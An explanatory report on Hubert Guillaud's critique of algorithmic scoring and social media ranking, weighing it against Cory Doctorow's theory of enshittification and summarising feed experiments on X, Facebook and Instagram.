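# Hubert Guillaud on recommendation algorithms, social media platforms and enshittification

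## Who is Hubert Guillaud, and where does the critique of platforms start?

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about digital systems and the people they affect, such as benefit claimants, school-leavers, couriers, office staff and social media users. Guillaud edited InternetActu.net, an online magazine about digital technology and its social effects, for years, and now writes the site *Dans les algorithmes* ("Inside the algorithms"). In 2025 La Fabrique, a Paris publisher of left-wing political essays, published Guillaud's book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society"). Social media is one of many subjects in this work, and the criticism of it rests on an older argument about who gains when an institution replaces a judgement with a calculation.

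InternetActu had close ties to Fing, a French think tank on digital technology whose website still links to the magazine. Guillaud was an expert there and had edited the magazine, according to the introduction to Souveraine Tech's *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022), an interview of 8 April. He was still the editor when Berthier (2021), in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, interviewed him at length for a Belgian cultural organisation about whether the left could have a digital policy. Porlan (2022), in *Hubert Guillaud, journaliste spécialiste des systèmes techniques et numériques*, the caption to a press portrait from November, mentions his book *Coincés dans Zoom* ("Stuck in Zoom"), published the month before. Its subtitle is "Who profits from remote working?", and Guillaud asks much the same question about welfare software and video feeds.

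Guillaud has written about the theme of his 2025 book since at least 6 February 2018, when InternetActu published his article "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm"). ANAS, the French association of social workers, later cited the article in a text on rule by algorithm. In the book, Guillaud argues that administrations and companies increasingly settle social questions by scoring people, and that the scores serve cost-cutting and control while appearing technically neutral. Who gets a benefit, a university place or a job interview then depends on a calculation that people can rarely see or contest.

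Social media is another field of this kind, like welfare, school admissions and hiring, except that the score applies to a post and determines how many people see it. The stakes are much lower, because a user whose post scores badly loses some readers, whereas losing housing benefit can leave a family unable to pay the rent.

### What a feed calculates

*Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a French briefing from the online library of Enssib, the national school for librarians, estimates that people publish tens or even hundreds of millions of texts, photos and videos on social networks every day. Platform operators use two main kinds of algorithm to manage this content. Moderation algorithms look for material that is plainly illegal or breaks the platform's terms, and the operator then deletes it, stops it from earning advertising income or makes it harder to find. Recommendation algorithms,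 which matter most for this report, deal with the rest.

A recommendation system is software that selects which items to show a user, usually by predicting how that user will react to each. Ranking orders the selected items by a score, which determines what the user sees first and what hardly anyone sees. These reactions are called engagement, and include clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and anything else the platform can measure. A chronological feed skips most of these steps and lists posts from the accounts a user follows in order of time.

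A small example with invented numbers shows where the human choice comes in. Suppose the software predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, against 4% and 3% for post B. If the platform counts a reply as worth ten likes, the scores are

- post A: 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- post B: 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34

and B goes on top. If a reply counts the same as a like, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, and the order flips. The posts are the same and so is the user. Somebody at the company changed a weight, and with it the optimisation objective, which is the quantity the system exists to increase. Real systems use many more predictions than two, but they too need someone to decide what counts and for how much. Guillaud's economic argument is about what guides that decision.

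### "After money, always!"

Souveraine Tech opened the 2022 interview by asking what the world is running after with all its new tools. Guillaud replied, "After money, always!" The slogan alone is not worth much, and plenty of people would agree with it without thinking about algorithms. Guillaud went on to give more specific reasons.

The first is scale. A company that connects everything, from accounts to orders to deliveries, can find savings and new sources of profit that it could not reach before. For Guillaud, Uber and the delivery platforms illustrated this perfectly. Such companies call their couriers independent and use commercial contracts where labour law used to apply, so they pay less in social contributions. Guillaud credited the Institut Rousseau, a French think tank, with showing that this independence is a fiction, and noted that judges in most Western countries were moving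 towards treating the couriers as employees. The companies also use software to measure couriers' working time and movements as finely as possible. Prices per trip collapse, and couriers do not know what the customer paid. Guillaud called this a form of Taylorism "on steroids", after the early twentieth-century method of timing factory work task by task.

Investors also fund such a company to dominate a market whatever the cost, and it does not need to be profitable yet. Guillaud described this as a race to monopoly. Tax avoidance helps too, and he cited an estimate that six American technology giants had set aside 100 billion dollars in ten years.

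Guillaud's point about very small sums leads most directly to social media. Digital systems can handle volumes that no human staff could, so a business can now live on something that brings in a hundredth of a euro or much less, provided it multiplies its customers and automates the whole chain. Guillaud named spam and online advertising as the model, one in which "nothing" can be worth something. If each view of an advertisement in a feed earns almost nothing, the operator needs an enormous number of views, and a ranking system that keeps people watching a little longer pays for itself. Guillaud did not draw this inference in the interview, but did describe TikTok's endless stream as a design for capturing attention in new ways.

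Guillaud took the historical part of that answer from Tim Wu, the American law professor who wrote *The Attention Merchants*. In Wu's account, as Guillaud relayed it, competition for attention always pushes content towards what is loudest, most shocking and most divisive. The public revolts, regulators step in, and the industry finds another technique. For example, when viewers got the remote control and the video recorder, television responded with subscription channels and faster editing. Wu's account suggests that the social media feed continues a long commercial pattern, which fits Guillaud's view that digital technology extends older forms of capitalism more than it breaks with them.

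None of this explains welfare offices, which have no shareholders. The 2021 interview explains them better. Guillaud told Berthier that digital tools had become the very lever of neoliberalism, the political programme that favours markets, competition and lean public spending. They serve it by cutting costs. In Guillaud's words, what is at stake in the alliance of digital technology with capitalism is producing as much or more for less money. An online yoga class needs no room and takes more people. A banking app costs less than thousands of advisers and their premises. France moved its driving theory test onto screens to lower the price of a licence. Anyone who looks only at costs will choose the digital version every time, and Guillaud feared that no activity could avoid being digitised.

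A public service under austerity therefore behaves somewhat like a firm seeking profit, because both treat the cheaper process as the better one. Guillaud objected that "efficiency" here usually means only lower spending. One could equally judge a benefits office by its generosity and by how many people it reaches. French administrations had instead built systems to look for overpayments. Guillaud put benefit fraud at between 1 and 10 billion euros and tax fraud at 100 billion or more, yet said that courts had convicted more people of benefit fraud than of tax fraud since 2016. The comparison is rough because his range for benefit fraud is so wide, but even the top of that range is at most a tenth of his figure for tax fraud. Meanwhile, the charity Secours catholique estimated that about 30% of people entitled to benefits did not claim them.

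A year later Guillaud described one such system in more detail to Souveraine Tech. The CAF, the French family benefits offices, carried out 32 million checks in 2020 and profiled families with an undisclosed risk score. A change in income of 50 or 100 euros could trigger a check. In three quarters of the cases that the association Changer de Cap had observed, the family then temporarily lost all its benefits, including those not under review. Cases that reach a campaigning association are probably worse than average, so this proportion should not be generalized to all 32 million checks.

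School admissions show a different fault. Designers of systems that sort pupils keep refining the formula in the name of fairness, for instance by adjusting a pupil's average for the level of the class. Guillaud warned in 2021 that the criteria end up obscuring the purpose, and that pursuing justice by calculation may produce none. He called this *délire calculatoire*, a calculating delirium. He had little faith in open code or public ownership of data as cures, because he thought calculations reduce reality to a version that a computer can process and a person no longer can, whoever owns them. He leaned towards bans and taking some activities off computers altogether.

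Neither interview reconciles the claim that money always decides with the continued spread of video surveillance. Guillaud said in 2021 that official reports find very small effects from it for what it costs, and in 2022 that it "produces nothing". If money always decided, a town hall that read those reports would stop buying cameras. The vendor still makes a sale, but the buyer's decision needs a further explanation. Guillaud offered a plausible one in people's near-religious trust in numbers, which gives them "an illusion of control". His full position is therefore about money and belief together, and "after money, always" overstates it.

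### Reading for a French public

Most of what Guillaud publishes consists of long readings of other people's work, much of it in English. His articles on *Dans les algorithmes* from autumn 2026 give a fair idea of the range. *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie* (Guillaud, 2026), which takes about half an hour to read, mainly presents three extracts from *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a book by JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine on labour organising in the technology industry. The arguments in the extracts are Tan and Redwine's. *Le travail intellectuel est-il en train de devenir vain ?* (Guillaud, 2026) is labelled an editorial but begins by quoting at length from an essay in the American magazine *Noema*, in which Aaron Horwath, who directs AI at a technology company, asks why everyone in the sector seems so sad.

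Guillaud reviews French authors in the same way, but with more personal commentary. Guillaud (2026), in *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, reviewed a book by the researcher Frédéric Kaplan, who coined the term "linguistic capitalism" in 2011. Kaplan's history starts with Google, which ranked web pages by their words and then made its fortune by auctioning words to advertisers, so that anything with a name can be put up for auction. Guillaud retold that history and concluded, in bold type, that language is power more than ever and that a few companies are seizing it. This conclusion can safely be attributed to Guillaud, who plainly shares it with Kaplan.

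Many sentences are harder to attribute. French journalism lets a writer move from summary to comment without a new "according to", and Guillaud often does. In the 2022 interview, a summary of the researcher Kate Crawford's book on artificial intelligence uses "she explains" and "she stresses", and then includes the remark that systems of calculation "have objectives, but are not objective". The remark fits the example of the two posts exactly, but it is unclear from the grammar whether it is Crawford's thought or Guillaud's comment.

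It is safest to credit Guillaud with views stated in the first person ("for my part", "it seems to me"), explicit verdicts, and claims repeated over the years in Guillaud's own words, such as that technology is never neutral. Favourable coverage of a book is weaker evidence, because it shows only that Guillaud found the argument worth a French reader's time. Sometimes Guillaud relays a view and then explicitly adopts it. In 2021 Guillaud quoted Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep, who hold that citizens cannot reclaim digital technologies for their own ends, and then declared that hopes of an alternative digital world had been a reformism that "moved no lines".

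Guillaud (2026) comments on the way of thinking behind this critique at the start of *IA : un conflit de classe*, an editorial of 15 October: "My reading of the world is sometimes a bit binary, I readily admit." The next sentence begins with "but", and the editorial goes on to argue that attitudes to AI divide by class, with supporters at the top of society and opponents at the bottom. A month earlier, in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) had praised the essayist Irénée Régnauld for getting past the simplifications of both technology's champions and its enemies.

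The October editorial rests on what Guillaud has noticed in "the many spaces" of daily work and on a string of press reports, one of which fits poorly with the editorial's argument. Guillaud cites a May 2026 Gallup survey on American opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The survey found that opposition did not vary significantly with income or education. Guillaud presents this alongside the activist Saul Levin's claim that the conflict pits the top against the bottom, as though the two agreed. They can agree if "the top" means a few executives and investors, too few to show up in a poll. But Guillaud's claim is about the highest occupational groups in general, and a division of that kind should have shown up to some degree in the figures for income and education.

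## How does Guillaud say ranking changes what people see and do?

Together, Guillaud's pieces on ranking describe a loop. A platform records how people react to posts, predicts how they will react to the next ones, and ranks those posts by their weighted scores. People who want readers then learn what scores well and write accordingly, which gives the platform new reactions to record. Ranking can therefore change what people say in public as well as what they read.

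Guillaud wrote an editorial on recommendation in March 2026, *Perdu(e)s dans les transformations des recommandations* ("Lost in the transformations of recommendations"), and another in June on why we risk staying stuck in disinformation. Two readings from that autumn concern the loop, one about activists who exploit it and the other about Google. In both, Guillaud mostly relays someone else's argument.

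### Signals, weights and the people who adapt

The loop starts from weak evidence about what people want. Trattner (2026), a researcher on news recommendation systems, points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that someone may finish a video out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. Trattner imagines a person who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. Platforms have begun to ask people more directly what they want. In October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, but it combines those descriptions with the existing signals, so past behaviour still affects what they see.

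Guillaud's material deals more with anger. In *Mini-manuel d'insurrection informationnelle* ("Mini-manual of informational insurrection"), Guillaud (2026) presents a blog post by Nikos Smyrnaios, who studies the political economy of digital media. Smyrnaios discusses a handbook from the campaign that won Lula another term as president of Brazil. It sets out the methods of André Janones, a member of parliament and campaign strategist. According to the handbook, the algorithm selects content by the size of the reactions it will provoke, "positive or negative", so an insult in the replies helps a post as much as a thank-you does.

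To see what such a rule does, take the two posts from the earlier example again. Post A is now a helpful explanation of a new law, with the same 10% chance of a like and 1% chance of a reply. Post B is an attack on a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 and a reply is worth 10, the scores are

- post A: 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- post B: 0.04 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.64

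and B wins easily. If both reactions are worth 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.10. The two posts draw level when a reply is worth 1.2 likes, so even a slight preference for replies puts the attack on top. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the replies are angry.

Suppose the author of post A notices this and adds a rude remark about the minister responsible for the law. Some readers dislike the new tone, so the chance of a like falls to 6%, but the chance of a reply rises to 5%. With replies worth 10, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.56, so the company's choice of weight rewards rudeness even though the company never asked for it. With equal weights, the score stays at 0.11 and the author gains nothing by being rude.

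Janones's followers adapt in this way deliberately and as a group. Smyrnaios applauds the tactic, because these activists have worked out the rules of social networks while traditional political organisations still treat them as a place to leave press releases. But Smyrnaios also worries that participants suspend their critical judgement for the sake of the cause, each becoming "a node of amplification" in a coordinated network. Guillaud calls these doubts pertinent and recommends the post, so Guillaud seems to share them. It is less clear whether Guillaud vouches for the handbook's description of the algorithm, which reaches readers at third hand. The handbook is good evidence that some activists believe in the rule and act on it, but poor evidence that the rule is correct, since a winning campaign will tend to credit its own methods whatever the reason it won.

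### Words with a price

In his September review of Frédéric Kaplan's book, Guillaud describes a similar loop in Google's search engine. Google combined its page ranking with an auction for words, so a search for "plumber" produces both a list of pages and a chance to sell the word. According to the review, Google's turnover in 2020 was 493 million dollars a day.

Kaplan concludes that Google's business depends less on an economy of attention than on an economy of expression. Google sits between people and what they write, and it profits from steering the writing with tools such as autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a phrase, and automatic correction. Kaplan says Google corrects us because it can make money from words, and that the corrections tend towards expressions with a higher market value.

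Kaplan's account differs from the account of attention that Guillaud took from Tim Wu. In Wu's history, the seller of attention gains when people keep watching, so content gets louder. In Kaplan's account, Google gains when people use words that advertisers want, so one would expect language to become more uniform and more commercial. Both could happen at once, even on the same service, but each needs its own evidence, and Google's turnover shows only that words are valuable. Testing the claim about corrections would require comparing Google's suggestions with the auction prices of the alternatives it could have suggested.

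Guillaud (2026) had a different reservation about Kaplan's essay, remarking in *La liste* ("The list") in November that it often seemed "depoliticised". He paired the essay with a book by Cécile Alduy, a professor of literature at Stanford, about the lists of words that American federal agencies used to purge their documents and websites after Donald Trump's decrees of January 2025. Guillaud thinks describing the capitalism of words is not enough, because people in power also use words as weapons. The same reservation applies to a social media feed, whose owner may want political influence as well as income.

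### Switching a feed on and off

Researchers can test whether ranking changes people by altering it for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with the rest. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe how Guess and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, by replacing the personalised feed with a chronological one. People engaged less and saw a substantially different amount of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization. This result appears to count against the view that ranking shapes opinion.

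Gauthier and colleagues saw a gap in that inference. Switching off a personalised feed may not reverse changes it has already caused, such as people following new accounts. To measure the feed's effect, researchers also have to switch it on for people who were not using it.

This was possible in 2023 because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study contained a large experiment on switching it off (3,759 people) and a smaller one on switching it on (1,206 people).

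Switching on the algorithmic feed affected how much people used X and some of their political views. Of the people who switched, 82% kept up or increased their use of X, against 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. About 25% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 20% in the comparison group, and they were 7 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift that would take someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 55th percentile. Life satisfaction did not change, and neither did party allegiance or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly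 people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Switching it off had no significant effect on any of the political measures, as in the Meta study.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. The two feeds differed a good deal:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
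| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The first row fits the idea that X ranked posts by reactions, but it exaggerates the point, since posts also get more likes when the algorithm shows them to more people. The fall in news is the largest change in the mix of sources, and may matter as much for public debate as the better-known tilt to the right. That tilt is relative, as liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one in both feeds.

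The most useful finding for Guillaud's argument is that participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. When the researchers reconstructed what these people would see in a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The ranking had changed which accounts they followed, and that change would remain if they turned the ranking off. This supports the claim that ranking changes behaviour as well as exposure, and it may help explain why the Meta study found no effect.

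It is not yet a full explanation. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else, perhaps in how much they like to be in control, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits but could not rule this out. The political effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. The figures above describe an earlier version of X's system. According to *X's Grok-Powered Algorithm* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, the company rebuilt its core in January 2026 around the architecture of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

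### Does hostility pay?

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, which counts against the idea that X's ranking made people hate their opponents more, at least within seven weeks. But a different experiment on X shows that ranking can have this effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down some participants' algorithmic feeds and up others'.

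Moving the posts changed participants' mood as well as their feelings about the other party. With fewer hostile posts, participants rated themselves about 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad while using the feed. With more hostile posts, anger rose by 5 points and sadness by 4. Calm and excitement did not change, and the effects on mood had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

The two results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed the amount of hostility in feeds, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two existing feeds that differed in many ways, though perhaps not much in hostility. So the order of posts can affect how partisans feel about each other, but this does not mean that commercial ranking always makes those feelings worse.

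Piccardi and colleagues also looked at engagement, and their results do not fit easily with the idea that outrage prevails because it earns money. Political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Reranking also had no measurable effect on how often people visited. Participants shown fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 sessions a day against 1.53 in their control group, and those shown more averaged 1.53 against 1.65. If anything, extra hostility went with fewer visits, though these differences are well within chance. However, a drop of 2 or 3% would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and a study like this cannot detect one. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim, which Guillaud took from Wu, that competition for attention favours the most divisive content, but it does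 not refute it.

None of these experiments tests the other half of the loop, how ranking affects what people write, because they change only what readers see. One would expect from the Janones handbook that people in general post more angrily because ranking rewards it, but testing that would require an experiment on the people who post.

### Reactions or the owner's taste

Some French observers doubt that X ranks posts purely by the size of reactions, which would make its owner's politics matter little. La Grande Conversation's *Sarah Knafo et Elon Musk* (2026) describes two videos by Sarah Knafo, the candidate of the far-right party Reconquête in the 2026 Paris municipal election. She bites into a baguette in the first and carefully makes bread in the second. The first got 1.8 million views on X, thirty times as many as the second, although the second had better engagement indicators. La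 Grande Conversation asks whether Musk is behind this, a question it credits to two studies by the Institut Arago.

The case suggests favouritism, but a single pair of videos cannot rule out another explanation. A video that mostly reaches sympathisers will often get a higher rate of reactions than one that reaches a wider audience, so the less popular video might look more engaging for that reason alone.

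*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that Twitter's ranking tended to favour the right even before Musk bought the company. Twitter kept a random group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed and compared it with the personalised one. In six of the seven countries studied, personalised ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Perhaps right-wing posts drew more of the reactions that Twitter counted, in which case Guillaud's economic premise explains the tilt without any political intention. But an engagement rule and an owner's preference can push in the same direction, and an outsider who sees only the resulting feed cannot tell how much each contributes.

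### What about filter bubbles?

A rule that rewards any large reaction could well show people things they detest. The loop described above can therefore operate without a "filter bubble", in which, according to a popular criticism of recommendation systems, the software shows people only what they already agree with.

The evidence for strong bubbles is thin. Tarissan's lecture slides, *Algorithmes de recommandation & diversité*, summarise a 2015 study of 10.1 million Facebook users by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that echo chambers came mainly from people's social ties and that algorithmic filtering had a small effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite later studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that also found little sign of bubbles. On one measure in their own data from X, the algorithmic feed made the political posts shown to Democrats slightly less one-sided, raising the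 conservative share from 5.4% to 9.3%. The political posts Democrats saw were still overwhelmingly liberal.

There are milder kinds of narrowing. X's algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that without algorithmic curation, people's engagement would spread more evenly over the accounts they already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. Total engagement would fall on average but rise in about a third of the months. The more even spread results partly from the method, because its chronological feed contains only accounts the user has already retweeted.

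The finding about social ties also needs some care because it treats a person's contacts and the algorithm as separate causes, whereas Gauthier and colleagues show that on X the algorithm influenced whom people followed. Some contacts that people seem to have chosen freely may therefore be the result of an earlier ranking. This probably matters less for Facebook in 2015, where most contacts were friends and relatives, than for a service on which people mainly follow strangers.

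## What does Guillaud take from Doctorow's "enshittification"?

"Enshittification" is Cory Doctorow's term for the staged decline of a platform that first serves its users, then its business customers, and finally only itself. Doctorow, a science-fiction writer, journalist and campaigner for civil liberties online, covers many of the same companies as Guillaud, but Guillaud doesn't seem to use the word often. Web searches for "enshittification", its French forms "merdification" and "emmerdification", and Doctorow's name found no article or interview in which Guillaud summarises, endorses or extends the idea. These searches don't cover the text of *Les algorithmes contre la société* and could easily have missed a page in the large archive of *Dans les algorithmes*, so he may well have used the term somewhere, but there is no good basis yet for calling him a follower of Doctorow.

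Guillaud also gave his economic explanation first, in the interview "After money, always!", which Souveraine Tech published in April 2022, nine months before the essay that made Doctorow's word famous. The two critics describe much the same harm but explain it differently, so comparing them is useful even if Guillaud never did.

The blogger Ploum published a French version of Doctorow's essay in June 2023 under the name "merdification". Derrac, who keeps a public log of links on digital subjects, recommended it as a concept one really needs to have in mind these days. Others prefer "emmerdification", which echoes *emmerder*, to annoy someone, and so suggests that platforms annoy people as well as get worse. The English word went from a blog to the dictionary in a couple of years. The American Dialect Society made it word of the year for 2023, and Merriam-Webster added it, as Planet Money's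 *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) recounts.

### How a platform gets worse

Doctorow set out the stages in January 2023 in *Tiktok's enshittification*. Platforms are good to their users at first. Then they abuse those users to please business customers. Next they abuse the business customers too, "to claw back all the value for themselves", and then they die.

Doctorow (2024) returned to the theory in an essay the following February, with Facebook as the main example. In its early years, Facebook showed people posts from those they had chosen to follow and promised to respect their privacy. People joined and brought their friends, which created switching costs, meaning what a user loses by leaving a platform, such as contacts, an audience or an archive. A group of friends who all dislike Facebook may stay for years because they cannot agree on when to leave and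 where to go.

Facebook could then treat its users worse. It tracked them to sell cheap, well-targeted advertising, and it showed publishers' articles to users who hadn't asked for them. Once advertisers and publishers depended on Facebook, it charged advertisers more for a poorer service. Publishers had to post longer and longer extracts to reach even their own followers, which gave readers less reason to visit the publishers' sites.

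According to Doctorow's 2023 essay, two features of platforms make enshittification possible. The operator stands between two groups who need each other and can hold each hostage to the other. It can also easily change who gets what. A shopkeeper who wants to favour one supplier has to rearrange the stock, whereas a platform operator can change a weight in the ranking and change it back within hours.

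### The teddy bear

TikTok staff, for example, could give a video extra views by hand, whatever the recommendation system had predicted for it. Doctorow compares this practice, called "heating", to a funfair trick in which the man running a rigged stall lets one visitor win a giant teddy bear early in the day. The visitor then advertises the stall by carrying the bear around.

The trick takes very little from other creators, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 creators share a million views a day equally, so each gets 1,000. Staff then reserve 1% of all views for one creator and share out the rest as before. The other creators drop to 990 views, which hardly any of them would notice. The chosen creator gets 10,990 and tells everybody that TikTok is the place to be. Viewers also lose something, because one in every hundred videos they see is now there to suit TikTok.

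When enough similar creators have arrived, TikTok's staff can move the extra views to someone else. The first creator's audience then drops by 91%, even though the videos are as good as before. TikTok can use the same 1% to attract a different kind of creator, or sell it as paid promotion. Value moves from viewers and ordinary creators to the favoured creator, and later to TikTok.

Chayka (2025), in *The Age of Enshittification*, a column in *The New Yorker*, writes that heating made some videos go viral, inspired copycats and frustrated creators whose work did not get the same treatment. Like outsiders looking at Sarah Knafo's two videos on X, those creators cannot tell whether the platform promoted a video or it succeeded on its own. Heating is more direct than the weights in the earlier examples, because an employee picks which post to heat, whereas a new weight applies to every post.

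Heating proves that TikTok can reallocate an audience at will, which Doctorow's theory requires. On its own, it does not prove that TikTok has gone through his stages, because a company could use the same tool to give newcomers a first audience or to correct a system that keeps promoting the same few stars.

### What used to hold companies back

If operators have always had this power, something else must explain why many services got worse at about the same time. Doctorow (2024), in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, says that his early writing on enshittification "focused on its symptoms". His later work examines the causes. He argues that executives always wanted to take more from users and suppliers, but four restraints used to stop them.

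Competition is the most familiar check. A company that treats its users badly loses them if they have somewhere else to go, but for decades governments let large companies buy up their rivals. Regulation weakened as a result, because five large companies can agree on what to ask of a ministry more easily than a hundred competing firms can, and they have the money to press their case.

The third restraint is users' ability to escape by technical means, such as ad blockers. If a website earns 10 euros a year from each of 1,000 readers, and more intrusive advertising would raise this by 2%, the owner stands to gain 200 euros. That gain disappears if 20 readers get annoyed enough to install a blocker, and they will probably never uninstall it. The possibility of blocking therefore protects all readers, including those who have never heard of it. This protection is much weaker in phone apps. In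 *Uscire dal merdocene*, a review of Doctorow's 2025 book for the Italian weekly *Internazionale*, Milani (2026) explains that manufacturers build products that resist modification, and that "anti-circumvention" laws let them pursue anyone who modifies the products anyway.

The last restraint is the bargaining power of technology workers. When skilled staff were scarce, they could refuse to spoil a product they were proud of, and could find another job within days. After the mass layoffs that began in 2022, refusing became riskier.

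Guillaud comes closest to Doctorow on this last point, though again through other people's work. The extracts from Tan and Redwine's book that Guillaud presented in November 2026 describe how employees' power grew and then collapsed. Twitter's employees played a decisive part in removing Donald Trump from the platform in January 2021, against the view of the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Google's employees got the company to give up work on military weapons. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed 80% of the staff, which ended an attempt to form a union and, according to Tan and Redwine, showed other executives that they could do the same. Microsoft dismantled its AI ethics teams, and Mark Zuckerberg restricted political discussion on Facebook's internal forums.

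Tan and Redwine think the protests helped to provoke the backlash by giving a previously scattered group of billionaires a reason to unite, a complication missing from Doctorow's list. A restraint that works can provoke opposition, and it then needs more than a good labour market to survive. Tan and Redwine are also mainly concerned with military contracts, surveillance and the industry's alliance with Trump, whereas in Doctorow's theory products get worse when staff lose power.

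### Bad laws, or the purpose of the technology?

Doctorow puts most of the blame on policy. Plutopia News Network's introduction to its interview *Cory Doctorow* says he blames not just greed but an "enshittogenic" environment of weak antitrust law, captured regulators and diminished worker power. *Vous ne pouvez combattre l'enshittification*, a French translation of a text by Doctorow, encourages readers to use the secure messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. It says that doing so will improve their lives but won't fight enshittification, because the cause is bad legislation, not individual mistakes.

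Guillaud puts the blame further back, saying in the 2022 interview that digital technology is deployed only because it allows new economies of scale. According to the interview's headline, every cog in the digital world, "from floor to ceiling", serves a radicalisation of capitalism. On this view, a platform that squeezes its users is doing what its investors funded it to do, and its generous early years are part of the race to monopoly.

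Google illustrates the difference. In Chayka's summary of Doctorow, Google's search engine got worse and began to show advertisements and product links in place of relevant results. The history Guillaud retold from Kaplan has no good first stage, because the ranking that made Google useful was already the start of the business of selling words.

Guillaud does not say, in Doctorow's terms, whether decline is a departure from a better internet or the result one should have expected. For a single commercial platform, he would presumably say that it was to be expected, and Doctorow would partly agree. Doctorow's 2023 essay called enshittification "seemingly inevitable" in a market of this kind, and even in the later versions executives want to exploit people from the start. The two disagree about whether outside pressure can permanently keep executives from doing so.

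Doctorow's account of weakening restraints can explain why services got worse when they did, which the pursuit of money cannot do by itself if it has been constant. But his stages hardly apply to the French family benefits offices, which have no advertisers to please and no users to lure away from a rival. Guillaud's argument about cost-cutting does apply to them. For social media, the most reasonable position is probably a combination of the two accounts, in which platforms make their services worse in search of profit and can do so because the restraints on them have weakened.

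Guillaud's stronger wording, which describes deployment as "only" for economies of scale, also conflicts with history. A researcher created the web to share knowledge, and volunteers and universities built much of what followed. Guillaud's more recent review of Régnauld's book is less absolute, and one of its headings describes the anti-technology side as drifting into moralism. That makes it hard to attribute to Guillaud the belief that digital technology can only do harm, despite what the 2022 headline suggests.

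### Has the word outgrown the theory?

People now use "enshittification" for almost anything that has got worse. *L'emmerdification du web. Dépression de la rentrée* (Vitali-Rosati, 2026) is an example. Vitali-Rosati, a professor of literature in Montreal, looked for a sourdough bread recipe on the blog of a friend, David Larlet, and found that Larlet had taken down 22 years of archives because he did not want his writing to serve the technology giants and their AI. Vitali-Rosati shares the feeling and complains that text from language models is drowning out everything worth reading. The complaint is serious, but no platform attracted Larlet and then treated him worse. He published on his own site, and companies elsewhere took what he wrote.

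de Tena, in *Cory Doctorow*, a review of the Spanish edition, admits that journalists are partly to blame for the word being everywhere, and mentions having written a related piece on the end of physical formats. The same review quotes Doctorow's reply to this kind of use. The word, he writes in the book, is more than a way of saying that something has got worse. It names an analysis of how an online service deteriorates, how the process unfolds, and why the contagion makes everything worse at once. Doctorow has also said that he doesn't mind people using it loosely, since some of them will go on to read the theory. That is fair enough as a campaigning strategy. It does mean that the popularity of the word tells us very little about whether the theory is right.

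Vitali-Rosati's post could also be called nostalgic. He remembers the web as a dream of open discussion that he has shared for three decades. In *What to do when your internet is beginning to smell*, a review of Doctorow's book, Brooker (2025) begins with a general feeling that the world is getting worse, from the climate to life expectancy, before turning to the internet. People in that mood may accept a theory for the wrong reasons. Doctorow replies that he wants "a new, good internet", and that his argument does not require the founders of the old one to have been nice. He says they behaved better because they had to. That reply is incomplete because the free and generous service of the early years also depended on investors who were willing to lose money for a while, and stronger laws would not restore that willingness.

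It is harder to tell whether the stages apply generally. In *How to Save the Internet From Enshittification*, an interview for the American magazine *Jacobin*, Sala describes Doctorow as seeing a logic that repeats "with clockwork precision" and is now spreading from screens to physical products. But the theory has already had to change. In 2023, the last stage was the platform's death. In the book, as de Tena quotes it, the platform ends up as a giant heap of shit, which is a safer prediction, given that Facebook and Amazon are still operating.

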